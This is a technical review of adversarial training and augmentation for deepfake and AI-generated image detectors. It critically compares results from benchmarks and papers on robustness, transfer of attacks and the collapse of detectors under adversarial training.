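$$\sigma^{\text{adv}} = \sigma + \epsilon \cdot \nabla_{\sigma} L(x^{\text{adv}}, y; \theta)$$

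Here ε only sets the step size for the map and doesn't limit how much a pixel can change. The formula resembles FGSM without the sign function, so the blur changes most where the detector's loss is most sensitive to it.

In a second version, a neural network called a generator looks at the image and produces the map directly. The generator's weights, θ_G, change to raise the detector's loss while the detector's weights, θ_D, change to lower it:

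$$\min_{\theta_D}\max_{\theta_G} \sum_{(x,y)} \Big[ L(x,y;\theta_D) + L\big(G(x;\theta_G),y;\theta_D\big) \Big]$$

G(x; θ_G) is the blurred image. Computing gradients through a large detector several times per image takes a lot of compute, whereas the compute needed for the generator depends on its own size. In practice, training with two generators took about as much compute as training with three gradient steps.

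Wang and colleagues used one generator to make fake images look more real and another to make real images look more fake. A single generator would first have to classify each image as real or fake. Perfect generators would leave the detector nothing to learn from, but the team expected training to stop well short of that and hide only the obvious traces.

Separate generators could bring back label leaking, because each class gets its own style of blur, which the detector might learn to recognise. This would inflate the detector's results on blurred training images, but it couldn't directly explain better results on new fakes, because neither generator had blurred them.

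### The results on unfamiliar forgeries

Wang and colleagues trained detectors on a single forgery method, NeuralTextures, which alters facial expressions. They tested them on NeuralTextures, the other three methods in FaceForensics++ (DeepFakes, Face2Face and FaceSwap), and two other face-forgery datasets, Celeb-DF and DFD. The table gives the average AUC over all six for two standard networks. The last two columns are for a separate test with the same forgery method in training and testing, but with uncompressed (raw) training videos and lightly compressed (C23) test videos.

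| Training | Six test sets, EfficientNet | Six test sets, Xception | Raw to C23, EfficientNet | Raw to C23, Xception |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No augmentation | 69.84 | 68.06 | 66.35 | 65.70 |
| Gaussian noise | 69.97 | 69.85 | 69.66 | 74.09 |
| Gaussian blur | 70.05 | 69.93 | 77.63 | 78.42 |
| JPEG compression | 69.98 | 69.85 | 95.07 | 83.86 |
| All three conventional | 70.13 | 70.02 | 83.57 | 84.85 |
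| Additive adversarial (FGSM) | 72.93 | 69.84 | 66.49 | 79.47 |
| Adversarial blur, two generators | 75.55 | 72.59 | 95.93 | 95.28 |
| Adversarial blur, then FGSM | 76.63 | 73.35 | 95.80 | 95.14 |

The conventional augmentations hardly helped EfficientNet detect new forgery methods, and every adversarial method did better. The averages slightly understate the difference because they include NeuralTextures, on which every detector scored at least 98%. Over the five unfamiliar test sets alone, average AUC works out at 64.1% without augmentation, 64.4% with all three conventional methods and 72.3% with the full adversarial combination.

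Most of the gain came from Face2Face, which rose from 61.15% to 76.13%, and Celeb-DF, which rose from 57.48% to 68.45%. FaceSwap rose from 43.58% to 50.13%, which is chance. The original detector had ranked FaceSwap fakes as more real than real faces, and adversarial training removed this reversal without teaching the detector to recognise the fakes. Better ranking didn't always produce usable decisions, since accuracy on Face2Face was only 57.90% after the full treatment.

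The type of perturbation mattered more than the generator. When Wang and colleagues used a generator to add noise or shift pixels slightly, the detector did no better than the baseline. When they used gradient steps instead, average AUC was 71.69% for pixel shifts and 74.19% for blur. With one generator, the AUC for blur was almost the same (74.27%), and with a second it rose to 75.55%. Strengthening the attack from one step to three lowered AUC on DeepFakes, Face2Face and FaceSwap for both additive noise and blur.

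When video quality changes, two-generator adversarial blur has almost no advantage over plain JPEG augmentation on EfficientNet (95.93% versus 95.07%). This makes sense because JPEG and video compression damage images in similar ways. Additive adversarial training had no effect in this setting.

The Xception results agree only in part. Adversarial blur still comes first on new forgeries, but the full combination leads conventional augmentation by 3.3 points instead of 6.5. Additive adversarial training scores 69.84%, no better than Gaussian noise at 69.85%. FaceSwap stays below chance, at 46.16%. On the quality test, though, JPEG augmentation reaches only 83.86% and adversarial blur keeps a clear lead. The evidence therefore supports adversarial blur on both networks but additive perturbations on only one.

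### Was the conventional side tuned well enough?

Wang and colleagues tuned the conventional methods by choosing the settings with the best validation accuracy. If the validation images came from the same forgery method as the training images, as they usually do, this would favour settings that leave familiar cues intact. The chosen JPEG quality ranged from 60 to 100, much milder than the 30 to 100 of the original recipe. The chosen noise had a variance of at most 30. If the unit is brightness levels, that is a standard deviation of at most 5.5, and they tried nothing above about 7.

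The blur, by contrast, was heavy, with a variance drawn uniformly between 0 and 30, so a typical blur was nearly 4 pixels wide. The combination reused the three individual settings without retuning. On EfficientNet it reached 83.57% on the quality test, more than 11 points below JPEG compression alone. Tuning it for that test would have meant weakening or removing the blur.

The baselines also left a lot of room for improvement. In a further experiment, Wang and colleagues trained four detectors on all the forgery methods and video qualities in FaceForensics++. The full adversarial combination raised AUC on Celeb-DF by 15 to 17 points, to at most 76.82%, but the experiment didn't include conventional augmentation. Serrano and colleagues tested five undefended detectors, which averaged 79.8% on Celeb-DF. The two figures aren't strictly comparable because the networks and data preparation differ.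 Still, some of the benefit may come from repairing weaknesses that better-trained detectors don't have.

### Why targeted changes differ from random noise

In the linear example from the previous section, an adversarial change of 8 levels per pixel lines up with the forgery trace and moves the score by 80,000. Random noise with a standard deviation of 8 levels mostly cancels out across the pixels and only raises the standard deviation of the score from 3,000 to about 3,100. The detector can still use the trace, so training with noise of this size does almost nothing to make it learn other features.

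Blur works differently because it removes fine patterns and leaves coarse ones mostly intact. A Gaussian blur of width σ pixels multiplies the amplitude of a wave of frequency f, in cycles per pixel, by exp(−2π²σ²f²). With σ = 1, a ripple that repeats every 16 pixels keeps 93% of its amplitude, while a pixel-by-pixel checkerboard loses more than 99.9%. If the detector relies on fine upsampling traces like the checkerboard, blur forces it to find other evidence, at least on the blurred images.

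Strong noise can have a similar effect. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) point out in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* that random noise is spread evenly over all frequencies, while most of the energy in natural images is in the low ones, so noise masks the high frequencies first. They added waves of one frequency at a time to CIFAR-10 images and recorded the networks' errors. An ordinary network was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Networks trained with Gaussian noise or adversarial examples were much less sensitive to high frequencies, but slightly more sensitive to the lowest. The noise in these experiments was strong, with a standard deviation of up to about 25 brightness levels on CIFAR-10 and 100 on ImageNet. The gentle noise in the deepfake comparison may therefore have been too weak to change which frequencies the detector relied on.

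Adversarial training did no better than random noise at preparing models for everyday image damage. Averaged over 15 kinds of corruption, accuracy was 77.3% with ordinary training, 82.9% with Gaussian noise and 81.0% with adversarial training. On fog, both methods reduced accuracy from 90% to about 72%. AutoAugment, a varied mixture of image transformations, had the highest average accuracy on corrupted images, at 86.1%. Its accuracy on clean images was 96.9%, compared with 87.3% for adversarial training.

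Unlike fixed noise, online adversarial training adapts to the model, targeting whatever evidence it uses next. Yin and colleagues found that perturbations crafted against the ordinary network contained relatively more high frequencies, while those crafted against the adversarially trained network had shifted towards low ones. This adaptation may help a detector by driving it away from a fragile trace of one generator, or harm it by driving it away from the only trace there is, as blur did with SAN.

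Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Frequency Bias Matters*, offer more direct evidence that high-frequency cues are a problem for detectors. They trained four networks to separate celebrity photos from ProGAN faces, using images with the high frequencies removed. Accuracy on ProGAN fell, as expected, but two of the networks, ResNet18 and Xception, became better at recognising StyleGAN faces and images altered by compression, noise or FGSM. They also trained a small network whose performance on unfamiliar images improved for about six passes through the data and then declined. This fits their view that networks learn high-frequency cues late, though ordinary overfitting could produce the same curve.

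But matching frequencies isn't enough to predict what an augmentation will do. When Yin and colleagues trained a network on noise with the same frequency profile as fog, its accuracy on the densest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. The Fourier account also doesn't explain why adversarial blur should beat ordinary blur, since both remove high frequencies. Perhaps the adversary blurs the regions the detector currently relies on and leaves the rest sharp, so the detector learns to use more of the face. Or perhaps any uneven blur would have worked. A control with random blur maps, or maps computed for other images, could help distinguish these explanations, but Wang and colleagues didn't report one.

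### Newer work, and training on worst-case post-processing

Between random augmentation and a gradient attack lies a simple compromise: apply several ordinary edits to each image and train on the one that gives the highest loss. Fatima, Khan and Behzad (2025) do this in *Attack-Aware Deepfake Detection under Counter-Forensic Manipulations*. For each training image x, they draw a set 𝒦 of three edits and pick

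$$t^{*} = \arg\max_{t\in\mathcal{K}} L\big(t(x), y;\theta\big)$$

The edits come from six families: JPEG recompression, slight warping, removing noise and adding artificial grain, smoothing seams, small changes to the brightness curve, and the re-encoding typical of social apps. The method needs no gradient through the edit, so it works with real compression software. The search takes only three forward passes.

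Fatima and colleagues' detector reached an AUC of 100% on clean images and on all six kinds of edited image. This is weak evidence for the method, because the test set had 240 images, the test edits came from the same six families as the training edits, and a perfect score on clean images suggests that the task was easy or contained a shortcut. The reported accuracy gain on the hardest edit, artificial grain, from 94.2% to about 99%, comes from moving the decision threshold. They also didn't train a comparison detector on one randomly chosen edit per image, which is the same method with 𝒦 reduced to a single edit and would cleanly test whether choosing the worst case matters.

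Training on difficult edits can improve a detector even without a search for the edits that best fool it. *Realism to Deception* (2025) retrained an Xception detector on faces altered by beautifying filters, chosen because they disguise deepfakes. The strongest was a skin-softening filter followed by an AI face restorer. Training on it raised AUC on that combination from 21.27% to 90.26%, and AUC on the two milder filters to about 70%. Training on the mildest filter left AUC on the strongest at 24.37%. The paper calls this adversarial training, but the filters were fixed in advance, so it is closer to well-chosen augmentation. *FreqDebias* (2025) also targets a suspected weakness without using the detector to choose the edits. It alters the dominant frequencies of training fakes to make the detector use a wider range.

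Other studies show that how a developer uses conventional augmentation can matter a great deal. Yang (2026), in *Degradation-Consistent Paired Training for Robust AI-Generated Image Detection*, shows the network a clean and a degraded copy of each image and penalises any difference between its two responses. Compared with plain augmentation, this improved results under JPEG compression by 15.7% to 17.9%. *Is Artificial Intelligence Generated Image Detection a Solved Problem?* (2025) tested rotation, colour changes and masking on five detectors and found that they generally raised accuracy on real images but could lower it on fakes. *LOGER* (2026) relies on heavy augmentation but cites scaling studies in which augmentation couldn't fully offset the damage from compression and resizing, even with very large training sets.

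### What a fair comparison must equalise

A fair comparison first requires perturbations of equal strength. Matching the per-pixel size of random noise to that of an adversarial perturbation isn't enough, because noise of that size does almost nothing to the cue, as the linear example shows. It is better to try random changes at several strengths, up to the point where they start to harm clean accuracy, and compare the best result. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (Rusak, Schott and colleagues, 2020) did this for general image recognition. Properly tuned random noise matched the best earlier methods, and noise drawn from a distribution learned by an adversary improved results further. *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (2021) reports that Gaussian noise can look less effective than it is when every training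 image receives it, and that adding it to only half of each batch is a simple remedy.

The number of training samples also matters. The objective used by Wang and colleagues includes a clean and an attacked copy of each image, whereas their conventional methods altered some of the images without adding copies. Pellegrini, Pandolfini and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of extra copies in *Generalized Design Choices for Deepfake Detectors*. They trained four networks on images from older generators and tested them on images from the next generators to be released, with three runs per setting. Average AUC was 81.73% with one randomly augmented copy of each image, 86.82% with two and 93.74% with sixteen. Much of the gain from an adversarial method that doubles the data could come from the extra copies, which is why *Where Detectors Fail* (2026) compares its own adversarial samples with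 extra ordinary images from the same generator.

A fair comparison should also give both methods equal computation, because a developer who chooses the faster one can spend the saved time on longer training. Pellegrini and colleagues found that four passes through the data instead of one raised AUC from 90.11% to 93.72%, about the same as the gain from extra copies. If an adversarial method takes four times as long per pass, the method it is compared with should get four times as many passes.

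Finally, adversarial perturbations and ordinary augmentations need equal tuning. In the same study, replacing a harsh set of augmentations with a milder set that included up to three rounds of JPEG compression raised average AUC from 90.11% to 93.34%, and from 85.08% to 92.77% on the network that gained most. Part of the gain came from the milder set's resemblance to the processing that the benchmark applies to its test images. A fair comparison would try the same number of settings for each approach and choose among them using a forgery method absent from both the training data and the final test.

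The result can also depend on the metric. In *DFD-Lab* (2026), training with JPEG compression raised one detector's AUC on outside data from 50.4% to 69.1% but lowered its accuracy from 65.5% to 53.8%, and two other detectors showed the same pattern. Anyone comparing augmentations by accuracy alone would have rejected JPEG compression, even though it led to the best ranking of the videos and the detectors may only have needed a new threshold.

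## Does training on one attack protect against others?

A developer can't know which attack someone will use, so adversarial training is a good defence only if it also protects against attacks outside the training set. For deepfake detectors, it partly does. In the benchmark by Serrano and colleagues, training on one attack almost eliminated that attack's success on familiar videos and cut the success of other attacks by roughly half to two thirds. On videos from an unfamiliar dataset, attacks usually succeeded more often than they had without adversarial training. All of these attacks targeted the original detectors, so an attack adapted to the adversarially trained detectors could succeed more often.

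### How the benchmark works

The benchmark includes the detectors Xception, SRM, SPSL, RECCE and UCF. RECCE learns to reconstruct faces as well as classify them, and UCF is designed to separate traces shared by all forgery methods from those specific to one. Serrano and colleagues attacked the original detectors, which were trained only on clean images, with FGSM, four-step PGD and FPBA.

They retrained the detectors in eleven ways. Seven used examples crafted only on the detector's own architecture. Of these, three used one attack each, three used a pair of attacks, and one used all three. Three more used a single attack each but crafted the examples on several architectures, and the last combined all the attacks and architectures. They divided the adversarial 20% of each training set equally among the attacks and architectures in use, so a detector trained on three attacks saw a third as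 many examples of each as one trained on a single attack.

They tested each attack against each of the five original detectors, on images from both FaceForensics++ and Celeb-DF. They call a test "white box" when the attacked detector and the tested one share an architecture, even though the attacker doesn't have the retrained detector's weights.

The benchmark sorts attacks by whether attacker and defender share training data, model architecture and class balance, a scheme from *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (Alecci, Conti and colleagues, 2023). The "cross-dataset" label is misleading here because the attacked images come from Celeb-DF, but the attacker's and defender's models were both trained on FaceForensics++. About half of the attacks in these tests succeeded. Serrano and colleagues conclude that attackers don't need access to the defender's data, but the experiment can't support this because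 the attackers had that data.

### Protection between attacks

The table gives percentage attack success rates on FaceForensics++ for examples crafted on the same architecture as the target. Each figure is the average over the five detectors, with the range in brackets.

| Training examples | Tested on PGD | Tested on FGSM | Tested on FPBA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 99.6 | 71.7 | 85.8 |
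| PGD | 0.1 (0.0–0.3) | 31.1 (7.0–42.7) | 29.5 (10.9–37.9) |
| FGSM | 50.6 (7.9–72.0) | 0.4 (0.1–1.4) | 43.4 (24.9–68.5) |
| FPBA | 52.3 (38.7–66.0) | 32.1 (13.6–48.2) | 1.4 (0.0–6.7) |
| All three | 0.1 (0.1–0.2) | 1.6 (0.3–4.6) | 1.8 (0.1–7.3) |

After PGD training, FGSM still succeeded 42.7% of the time against SPSL and more than 40% against SRM and RECCE. This is surprising because FGSM is the weaker attack and stays within the same budget of 9 brightness levels. PGD training is meant to make detectors robust to every change within that budget, but these detectors have learned to handle PGD examples in particular.

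The success rate of PGD itself is suspiciously low. The PGD-trained detectors had an average clean AUC of 95.5%, which limits how accurate they can be on clean images. Suppose a detector misclassifies a share *a* of real images and a share *b* of fakes. A random real image then falls on the correct side of the threshold with probability 1 − *a*, and a random fake with probability 1 − *b*. Whenever both do, the fake outranks the real image, so

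$$\text{AUC} \;\ge\; (1-a)(1-b) \;\ge\; 1-a-b$$

An AUC of 95.5% on clean images means that the detectors' error rates on real and fake images add up to at least 4.5%, so they average at least 2.25%. Yet these detectors misclassified only 0.1% of PGD images. They apparently did better on attacked images than on clean ones, which was the sign of label leaking in ImageNet classifiers. This comparison assumes that the attacked set contained both real and fake images, which Serrano and colleagues don't specify. If it contained only fakes, the detectors might have learned to treat PGD noise as a sign of forgery, or most of their errors on clean images might have been on real ones.

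Serrano and colleagues describe the effect of PGD training as a fall from 99.6% to 20.2%, but the first figure is for PGD alone and the second is an average over all three attacks. The average fell from 85.7% to 20.2%, and the figure for PGD alone fell from 99.6% to 0.1%.

Protection varies widely between detectors. After PGD training, FGSM fooled Xception only 7.0% of the time, much less often than it fooled the other detectors. After FGSM training, PGD succeeded against SRM only 7.9% of the time, compared with 52% to 72% for the others. SRM had no such advantage after FPBA training, when PGD succeeded 64.1% of the time. The reported results include no repeated training runs, so it is hard to tell whether these differences come from the architectures or from chance.

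### Training on several attacks and source models

Training on all three attacks reduced their average success rate to 1.1%, but the test used the same three attacks, so this result doesn't show protection against others. Serrano and colleagues also trained on two attacks and tested on the third. All attacks in the table again come from the target's own architecture.

| Attack tested | No adversarial training | Trained on one other attack | Trained on both other attacks | Trained on all three |
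| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PGD | 99.6 | 50.6 (FGSM) or 52.3 (FPBA) | 29.7 | 0.1 |
| FGSM | 71.7 | 31.1 (PGD) or 32.1 (FPBA) | 29.7 | 1.6 |
| FPBA | 85.8 | 29.5 (PGD) or 43.4 (FGSM) | 35.7 | 1.8 |

The attack left out of training still succeeded about 30% to 36% of the time. Training on two attacks instead of one helped a lot against PGD but hardly at all against FGSM. Against FPBA, training on PGD alone protected better than training on PGD and FGSM together. That may be because the combined set contained only half as many PGD examples, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of training on a variety of attacks.

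Crafting the training examples on several source models gave more consistent gains. The next table shows success rates averaged over the three attacks. "Same" means the test examples came from the target's architecture, and "other" means they came from a different one.

| Training examples | FaceForensics++, same | FaceForensics++, other | Celeb-DF, same | Celeb-DF, other |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
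| None | 85.7 | 68.7 | 53.0 | 55.8 |
| PGD, own architecture | 20.2 | 34.2 | 58.4 | 59.9 |
| PGD, several architectures | 16.1 | 14.4 | 55.7 | 54.1 |
| FGSM, own architecture | 31.5 | 37.1 | 66.1 | 66.0 |
| FGSM, several architectures | 31.0 | 25.1 | 58.8 | 55.7 |
| FPBA, own architecture | 28.6 | 44.3 | 47.5 | 51.7 |
| FPBA, several architectures | 32.2 | 25.9 | 49.5 | 48.9 |
| All three, own architecture | 1.1 | 20.1 | 59.1 | 60.8 |
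| All three, several architectures | 5.2 | 6.2 | 57.3 | 57.0 |

On FaceForensics++, training on adversarial examples from more source models always reduced the success rate of examples from other architectures, for instance from 34.2% to 14.4% with PGD. But the test examples came from the same small set of models as the training examples. Serrano and colleagues left out one attack at a time but never left out a source model, so the results don't show how well a detector would work against examples from an unfamiliar architecture.

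Training on all the attacks and source models together, however, raised the attack success rate on the same architecture from 1.1% to 5.2%, with FPBA reaching 21.4% against SPSL and FGSM reaching 19.4% against SRM. Serrano and colleagues suggest that too many attacks and source models can harm training. A simpler explanation is that each combination of attack and source model made up less than 2% of the training set.

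Averages over source models can also make a detector look safer than it is. Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, crafted examples on each of 60 detectors, none adversarially trained, and tried them on all the others. Averaged over source models, AutoAttack succeeded 7.21% of the time, and CW-EOT, an attack designed to keep working after small rotations, shifts and added noise, succeeded 19.52% of the time. When they chose the most damaging source model and attack separately for each image, success rose to 64.48%. This choice excluded any source model that shared the target's architecture or had seen all of the target's training fakes.

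That figure is an upper bound for this pool of models, because choosing the best example requires knowing how the target responds to each one. An attacker who can make several attempts could get closer to it. The 6.2% in the benchmark by Serrano and colleagues is an average rather than a best case, so an attacker who can choose among source models might do considerably better.

Mamede and colleagues also measured what helps an attack transfer between models. AutoAttack's success rose by 22.34 percentage points when the source and target models shared the exact architecture. For CW-EOT, the largest effects came from shared pretraining (21.25 points) and shared training data (19.03 points). This suggests that developers who craft training examples on several source models should vary the data those models are trained on as well as their architectures.

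### Better on clean videos, worse under attack

On Celeb-DF, the protection largely disappeared. Training on all three attacks raised their average success from 53.0% to 59.1% when the examples came from the same architecture. Every attack left out of training succeeded more often than it had against the original detectors, whether the examples came from the same architecture or another. For example, after training on PGD and FGSM, FPBA's success rate rose from 45.5% to 64.1%. Only FPBA training reduced average success for examples from both the same architecture and another, and by at most seven points.

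By contrast, clean AUC on Celeb-DF rose from 79.8% to as much as 82.9% when training combined all attacks and source models. A developer who looked only at clean AUC would conclude that the detectors had learned more general signs of forgery.

One possible explanation is that attack success, unlike AUC, depends on the decision threshold. The success rate in this benchmark also counts images that the detector would have misclassified without an attack. By the inequality above, an AUC of 79.8% implies an average clean error of at least 10%, and the error could be much higher with a threshold suited to FaceForensics++. If retraining raised that error, the measured success rate would rise even if the perturbations had no more effect than before. Mamede and colleagues avoid this problem by counting only fakes that the detector caught before the attack. Serrano and colleagues don't report clean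 error rates at the threshold, so readers can't correct their results in the same way.

The split could also be real. Adversarial examples may act as ordinary augmentation, making the detector rely less on fragile details of FaceForensics++, which would help on clean images from elsewhere. But the detector may also learn a response to perturbations that works only on faces like those in training. In the linear example, the reversal rule depended on how far an attack moved the score. The same attack could move the score by a different amount on unfamiliar faces, and such a rule would then fail. This fits the suspicion of Serrano and colleagues that the detectors overfit to the artefacts of the attacks.

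The clean gain is uncertain because it is only two to three points, with no measure of variation between training runs. Every adversarial recipe with a reported clean AUC beat the baseline, which makes luck less likely. But they were all compared with the same baseline, and an unusually poor one would make every recipe look better. There was also no comparison with training with random noise of the same size.

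These comparisons use success rates because the benchmark's other measure, the attack mitigation rate, can point the wrong way. It is the relative fall in attack success:

$$\text{mitigation} = \frac{\text{success before} - \text{success after}}{\text{success before}}$$

The reported values appear to be averages of this ratio over detectors and attacks. Suppose training cuts one attack's success from 20% to 10% and raises another's from 80% to 100%. Average success rises from 50% to 55%, but the mitigation rates are +50% and −25%, which average +12.5%. This seems to have happened on Celeb-DF, where PGD training has a mitigation rate of +10.3% although average success rose from 53.0% to 58.4%. FPBA training shows the reverse, with a rate of −4.4% although average success fell to 47.5%.

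### The same method on everyday photographs

The mixture of 80% clean and 20% adversarial images comes from *DUMB and DUMBer* by Marchiori, Alecci and colleagues (2025), who trained networks to tell bicycles from motorbikes, cats from dogs, and men from women. For each task they combined two image sources (Bing and Google), three architectures, four class balances and ten training methods, which gives 240 models. They tested these with seven adversarial attacks and six simple edits, such as blur and noise. Their FGSM and PGD training used a budget of 0.2, or 51 of the 255 brightness levels, so the perturbations were far larger than those in the deepfake benchmark.

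The most effective method in the study was online adversarial training with a budget that grew during training. It reduced the success of some attacks by up to 96.69% on the bicycle task, and often by more than 60% when the original attack was strong. Training on the static sets was generally less effective, though part of the online method's advantage may have come from its varying budget.

In 20.53% of the tests, adversarial training made the attack more successful, but 72.53% of these failures involved attacks that had originally succeeded less than 20% of the time. Because deterioration is measured relative to the original success rate, a rise from 2% to 3% counts as 50%. When the original attack succeeded more than 40% of the time, the average deterioration in the failed cases was below 6%. FGSM training in the deepfake benchmark did worse, raising the average attack success rate on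 Celeb-DF by about a quarter.

Failures were more common with attacks unlike those in training. DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary, and Square, which uses random search instead of gradients, caused 47% of the failures, although they were two of the seven adversarial attacks. FGSM and PGD together caused 15%, and their close relatives RFGSM and BIM caused about 13% each. Square was usually weak to begin with, which may explain some of its failures.

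A difference in architecture mattered more than a difference in data. By design, attacker and defender had different architectures in two thirds of the study's adversarial tests, and these tests accounted for 81% of the failures. They had different image sources in half of the tests, which accounted for 48% of the failures, about what one would expect if source made no difference. In the deepfake benchmark, by contrast, changing the dataset did the most damage. Photos of cats from Bing and Google are probably much more alike than FaceForensics++ and Celeb-DF. On the hardest task, telling men from women, protection fell markedly when the image sources differed, and deepfake detection may be more like that task.

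Marchiori and colleagues also trained models with Gaussian noise, a control that the deepfake benchmark lacks. This raised clean performance by 0.14% on average, about the same as the best adversarial method (0.13%). The gains are tiny and the tasks were already easy, but the results suggest that any clean benefit needn't come from the adversarial part of the training.

### Attacks that change the content

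The adversarial attacks discussed so far all add small perturbations to an existing image. An attacker who can generate the image can change the generator instead. In *An Analysis of Recent Advances in Deepfake Image Detection*, Abdullah, Cheruvu and colleagues (2024) modified StyleCLIP, a tool that edits generated faces according to a text prompt such as "a face with lipstick". They adjusted the generator's weights until a surrogate detector labelled the edited face real, while a separate term in the loss kept the image quality high. The resulting image has no added noise, and its content differs visibly from the original.

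The eight detectors tested were each trained on ordinary fakes from the same type of generator. The strongest attack used a surrogate built on CLIP, a network trained on 400 million images with captions. It reduced the recall (the share of fakes caught) of a detector that uses frequency features by 88.35%, from 99.6% to about 12%. The most resilient detector, UnivCLIP, which is also based on CLIP, lost 12.47% of its recall.

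Abdullah and colleagues then fine-tuned the three most resilient detectors on these adversarial fakes. To let the attacker adapt too, they fine-tuned the surrogate on the same fakes and generated 1,000 new ones. After adversarial training, the loss of recall fell from 47.20% to 3.43% for Gram-Net, a texture-based detector. It fell from 12.47% to 1.12% for UnivCLIP and from 40.96% to 15.57% for Patch-Forensics, which examines small patches of the image.

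This is encouraging, but the before-and-after comparison is imperfect. The "before" figures are identical to those from the original attack, so they apparently come from different images than the "after" figures. If the adapted attack was weaker, that would explain some of the improvement. The attacker also kept the same generator and type of surrogate. Abdullah and colleagues caution that a different adaptation might still break these detectors, and describe adversarial training as an immediate remedy rather than a robust one.

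Since they trained on the altered fakes themselves, their experiment doesn't show whether training on pixel noise would help. No one seems to have tested that directly. Much protection seems unlikely, because such training covers only changes within a budget of 8 or 9 brightness levels, and adding lipstick or glasses changes many pixels by far more. The adversarial fakes also had, on average, frequency spectra like those of real images, without the clear artefacts of ordinary fakes. A detector trained to find those artefacts under a little noise would have much less to find.

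### Hardening without adversarial examples

Some changes to the detector itself may work as well as adversarial training. Abdullah and colleagues built a version of UnivCLIP on a network trained on two billion captioned images. They didn't train it on any adversarial fakes, yet attacks made with any of the three surrogates reduced its recall by at most 0.41%. However, this test was easier than it looks, because a software incompatibility prevented the researchers from also using the new network for the attack, which left the attacker without a surrogate of comparable strength.

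Shahjahan, Ben Hamza and colleagues (2026), in *On Improving Robustness of Deepfake Image Detectors*, instead gave detectors evidence that the attack doesn't try to control. They shuffled patches of the image to disrupt its content, extracted noise residuals, and described the distribution of frequency coefficients by four statistics: mean, variance, skewness and kurtosis. Kurtosis measures how often extreme values occur. For coefficients *c* with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it is

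$$\kappa = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{c-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^4\right]$$

Kurtosis depends on the fourth power of each value's distance from the mean, so rare, large values affect it most. Upsampling can leave isolated spikes in the spectrum, which raise the kurtosis. Shahjahan and colleagues argue that the attack moves the mean and variance towards those of real images but leaves these spikes in place.

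They added all of this to D³, the strongest of seven recent detectors they had tested on the fakes from Abdullah and colleagues. On the sets made to fool the three original surrogates and the adapted one, accuracy rose from 75.2–85.9% to 91.2–94.8%. Part of the gain may come from the training data, because the original D³ used its published weights, while the new version had trained on ordinary StyleCLIP fakes. The effect of kurtosis is oddly abrupt. On another StyleCLIP test set, accuracy was 85.30% with the mean alone, about 79% with two or three statistics, and 97.15% with all four. Repeated runs would show whether this pattern is real.

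The results for five weaker detectors are easier to interpret because the original and adversarially trained versions of each had trained on the same StyleCLIP data. Under the CLIP-based attack, adversarial training reduced the frequency detector's loss of recall from 88.35% to 9.80%. It reduced the loss for CNN-F, the detector trained with blur and JPEG compression, from 70.85% to 15.03%. The loss for Patch-Forensics fell only from 72.76% to 58.60%. Shahjahan and colleagues couldn't reproduce the much smaller loss of 40.96% that Abdullah and colleagues had measured for Patch-Forensics, which casts doubt on how much adversarial training helped it.

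The method gave much less protection against pixel noise. On RAID, a set of images with transferable adversarial perturbations, D³'s average precision rose only from 85.7% to 87.25%. This suggests that protection against altered content carries over poorly to added noise, although RAID's many abstract artworks may also have made the task harder.

Shahjahan and colleagues also tried an attack tailored to their defence, in what they describe as a preliminary experiment. The attack pushed the kurtosis of the fakes towards that of real images across the frequency bands, and reduced the improved frequency detector's recall by about 30%. The standard attacks had reduced it by between 9.80% and 27.81%, depending on the surrogate, so it isn't clear how much the tailoring added.

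## Why does adversarial training collapse for some detectors of AI-generated images?

After online adversarial training, several detectors of AI-generated images did no better than chance, even on clean images that they had classified almost perfectly before. The static adversarial sets in the deepfake benchmark did not cause this collapse. The most likely reason is that these detectors depend on traces so faint that the training attack can erase them, so an undecided score becomes the best output for every image. The optimiser may also get stuck before the detector learns to use more robust evidence. No published experiment seems to distinguish between the two explanations.

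### Twenty-four training runs

Zhang and colleagues trained four detectors on the ProGAN set and on a balanced subset of GenImage. CNNSpot is the standard network from the original ProGAN study. UnivFD puts a single linear layer on top of CLIP. FreqNet looks for high-frequency traces, and NPR for unusual relations between neighbouring pixels.

They trained each detector with three adversarial methods, using a default budget of 8/255. PGD training follows the formula of Mądry and colleagues. RAT adds random noise to the network's weights during training. TRADES keeps the ordinary loss on clean images and adds a penalty when an attack changes the output:

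$$\min_{\theta}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\Big[L(x,y;\theta)+\beta\cdot\max_{\delta\in S}\mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

Here f is the detector's output, the KL divergence measures how much the output on the attacked copy differs from the output on the clean image, and β weights the penalty. The table gives percentage accuracy first on clean images, then under white-box PGD with a budget of 8/255.

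| Detector and data | No adversarial training | PGD training | TRADES | RAT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CNNSpot, ProGAN | 99.9 / 0.0 | 50.6 / 49.9 | 50.1 / 6.5 | 50.2 / 0.9 |
| UnivFD, ProGAN | 98.8 / 0.0 | 69.6 / 0.0 | 95.5 / 0.0 | 98.3 / 0.2 |
| FreqNet, ProGAN | 95.8 / 0.1 | 57.8 / 45.3 | 50.6 / 8.4 | 50.7 / 0.5 |
| NPR, ProGAN | 95.7 / 0.2 | 51.5 / 51.5 | 51.5 / 16.2 | 50.8 / 0.4 |
| CNNSpot, GenImage | 95.5 / 0.0 | 50.7 / 49.7 | 55.2 / 9.4 | 50.0 / 0.7 |
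| UnivFD, GenImage | 91.8 / 0.0 | 49.7 / 0.7 | 56.8 / 0.0 | 51.8 / 15.9 |
| FreqNet, GenImage | 95.8 / 0.1 | 50.0 / 42.7 | 68.5 / 17.2 | 66.2 / 24.8 |
| NPR, GenImage | 95.4 / 0.3 | 61.7 / 52.5 | 51.5 / 50.6 | 60.1 / 19.5 |

PGD training reduced CNNSpot's clean accuracy on ProGAN from 99.89% to 50.63%. In 14 of the 24 runs, clean accuracy ended between 49% and 52%. Zhang and colleagues describe the collapse as consistent across all detectors and methods, but UnivFD on ProGAN kept 95.49% clean accuracy with TRADES and 98.32% with RAT. Neither method gave it any useful resistance to PGD.

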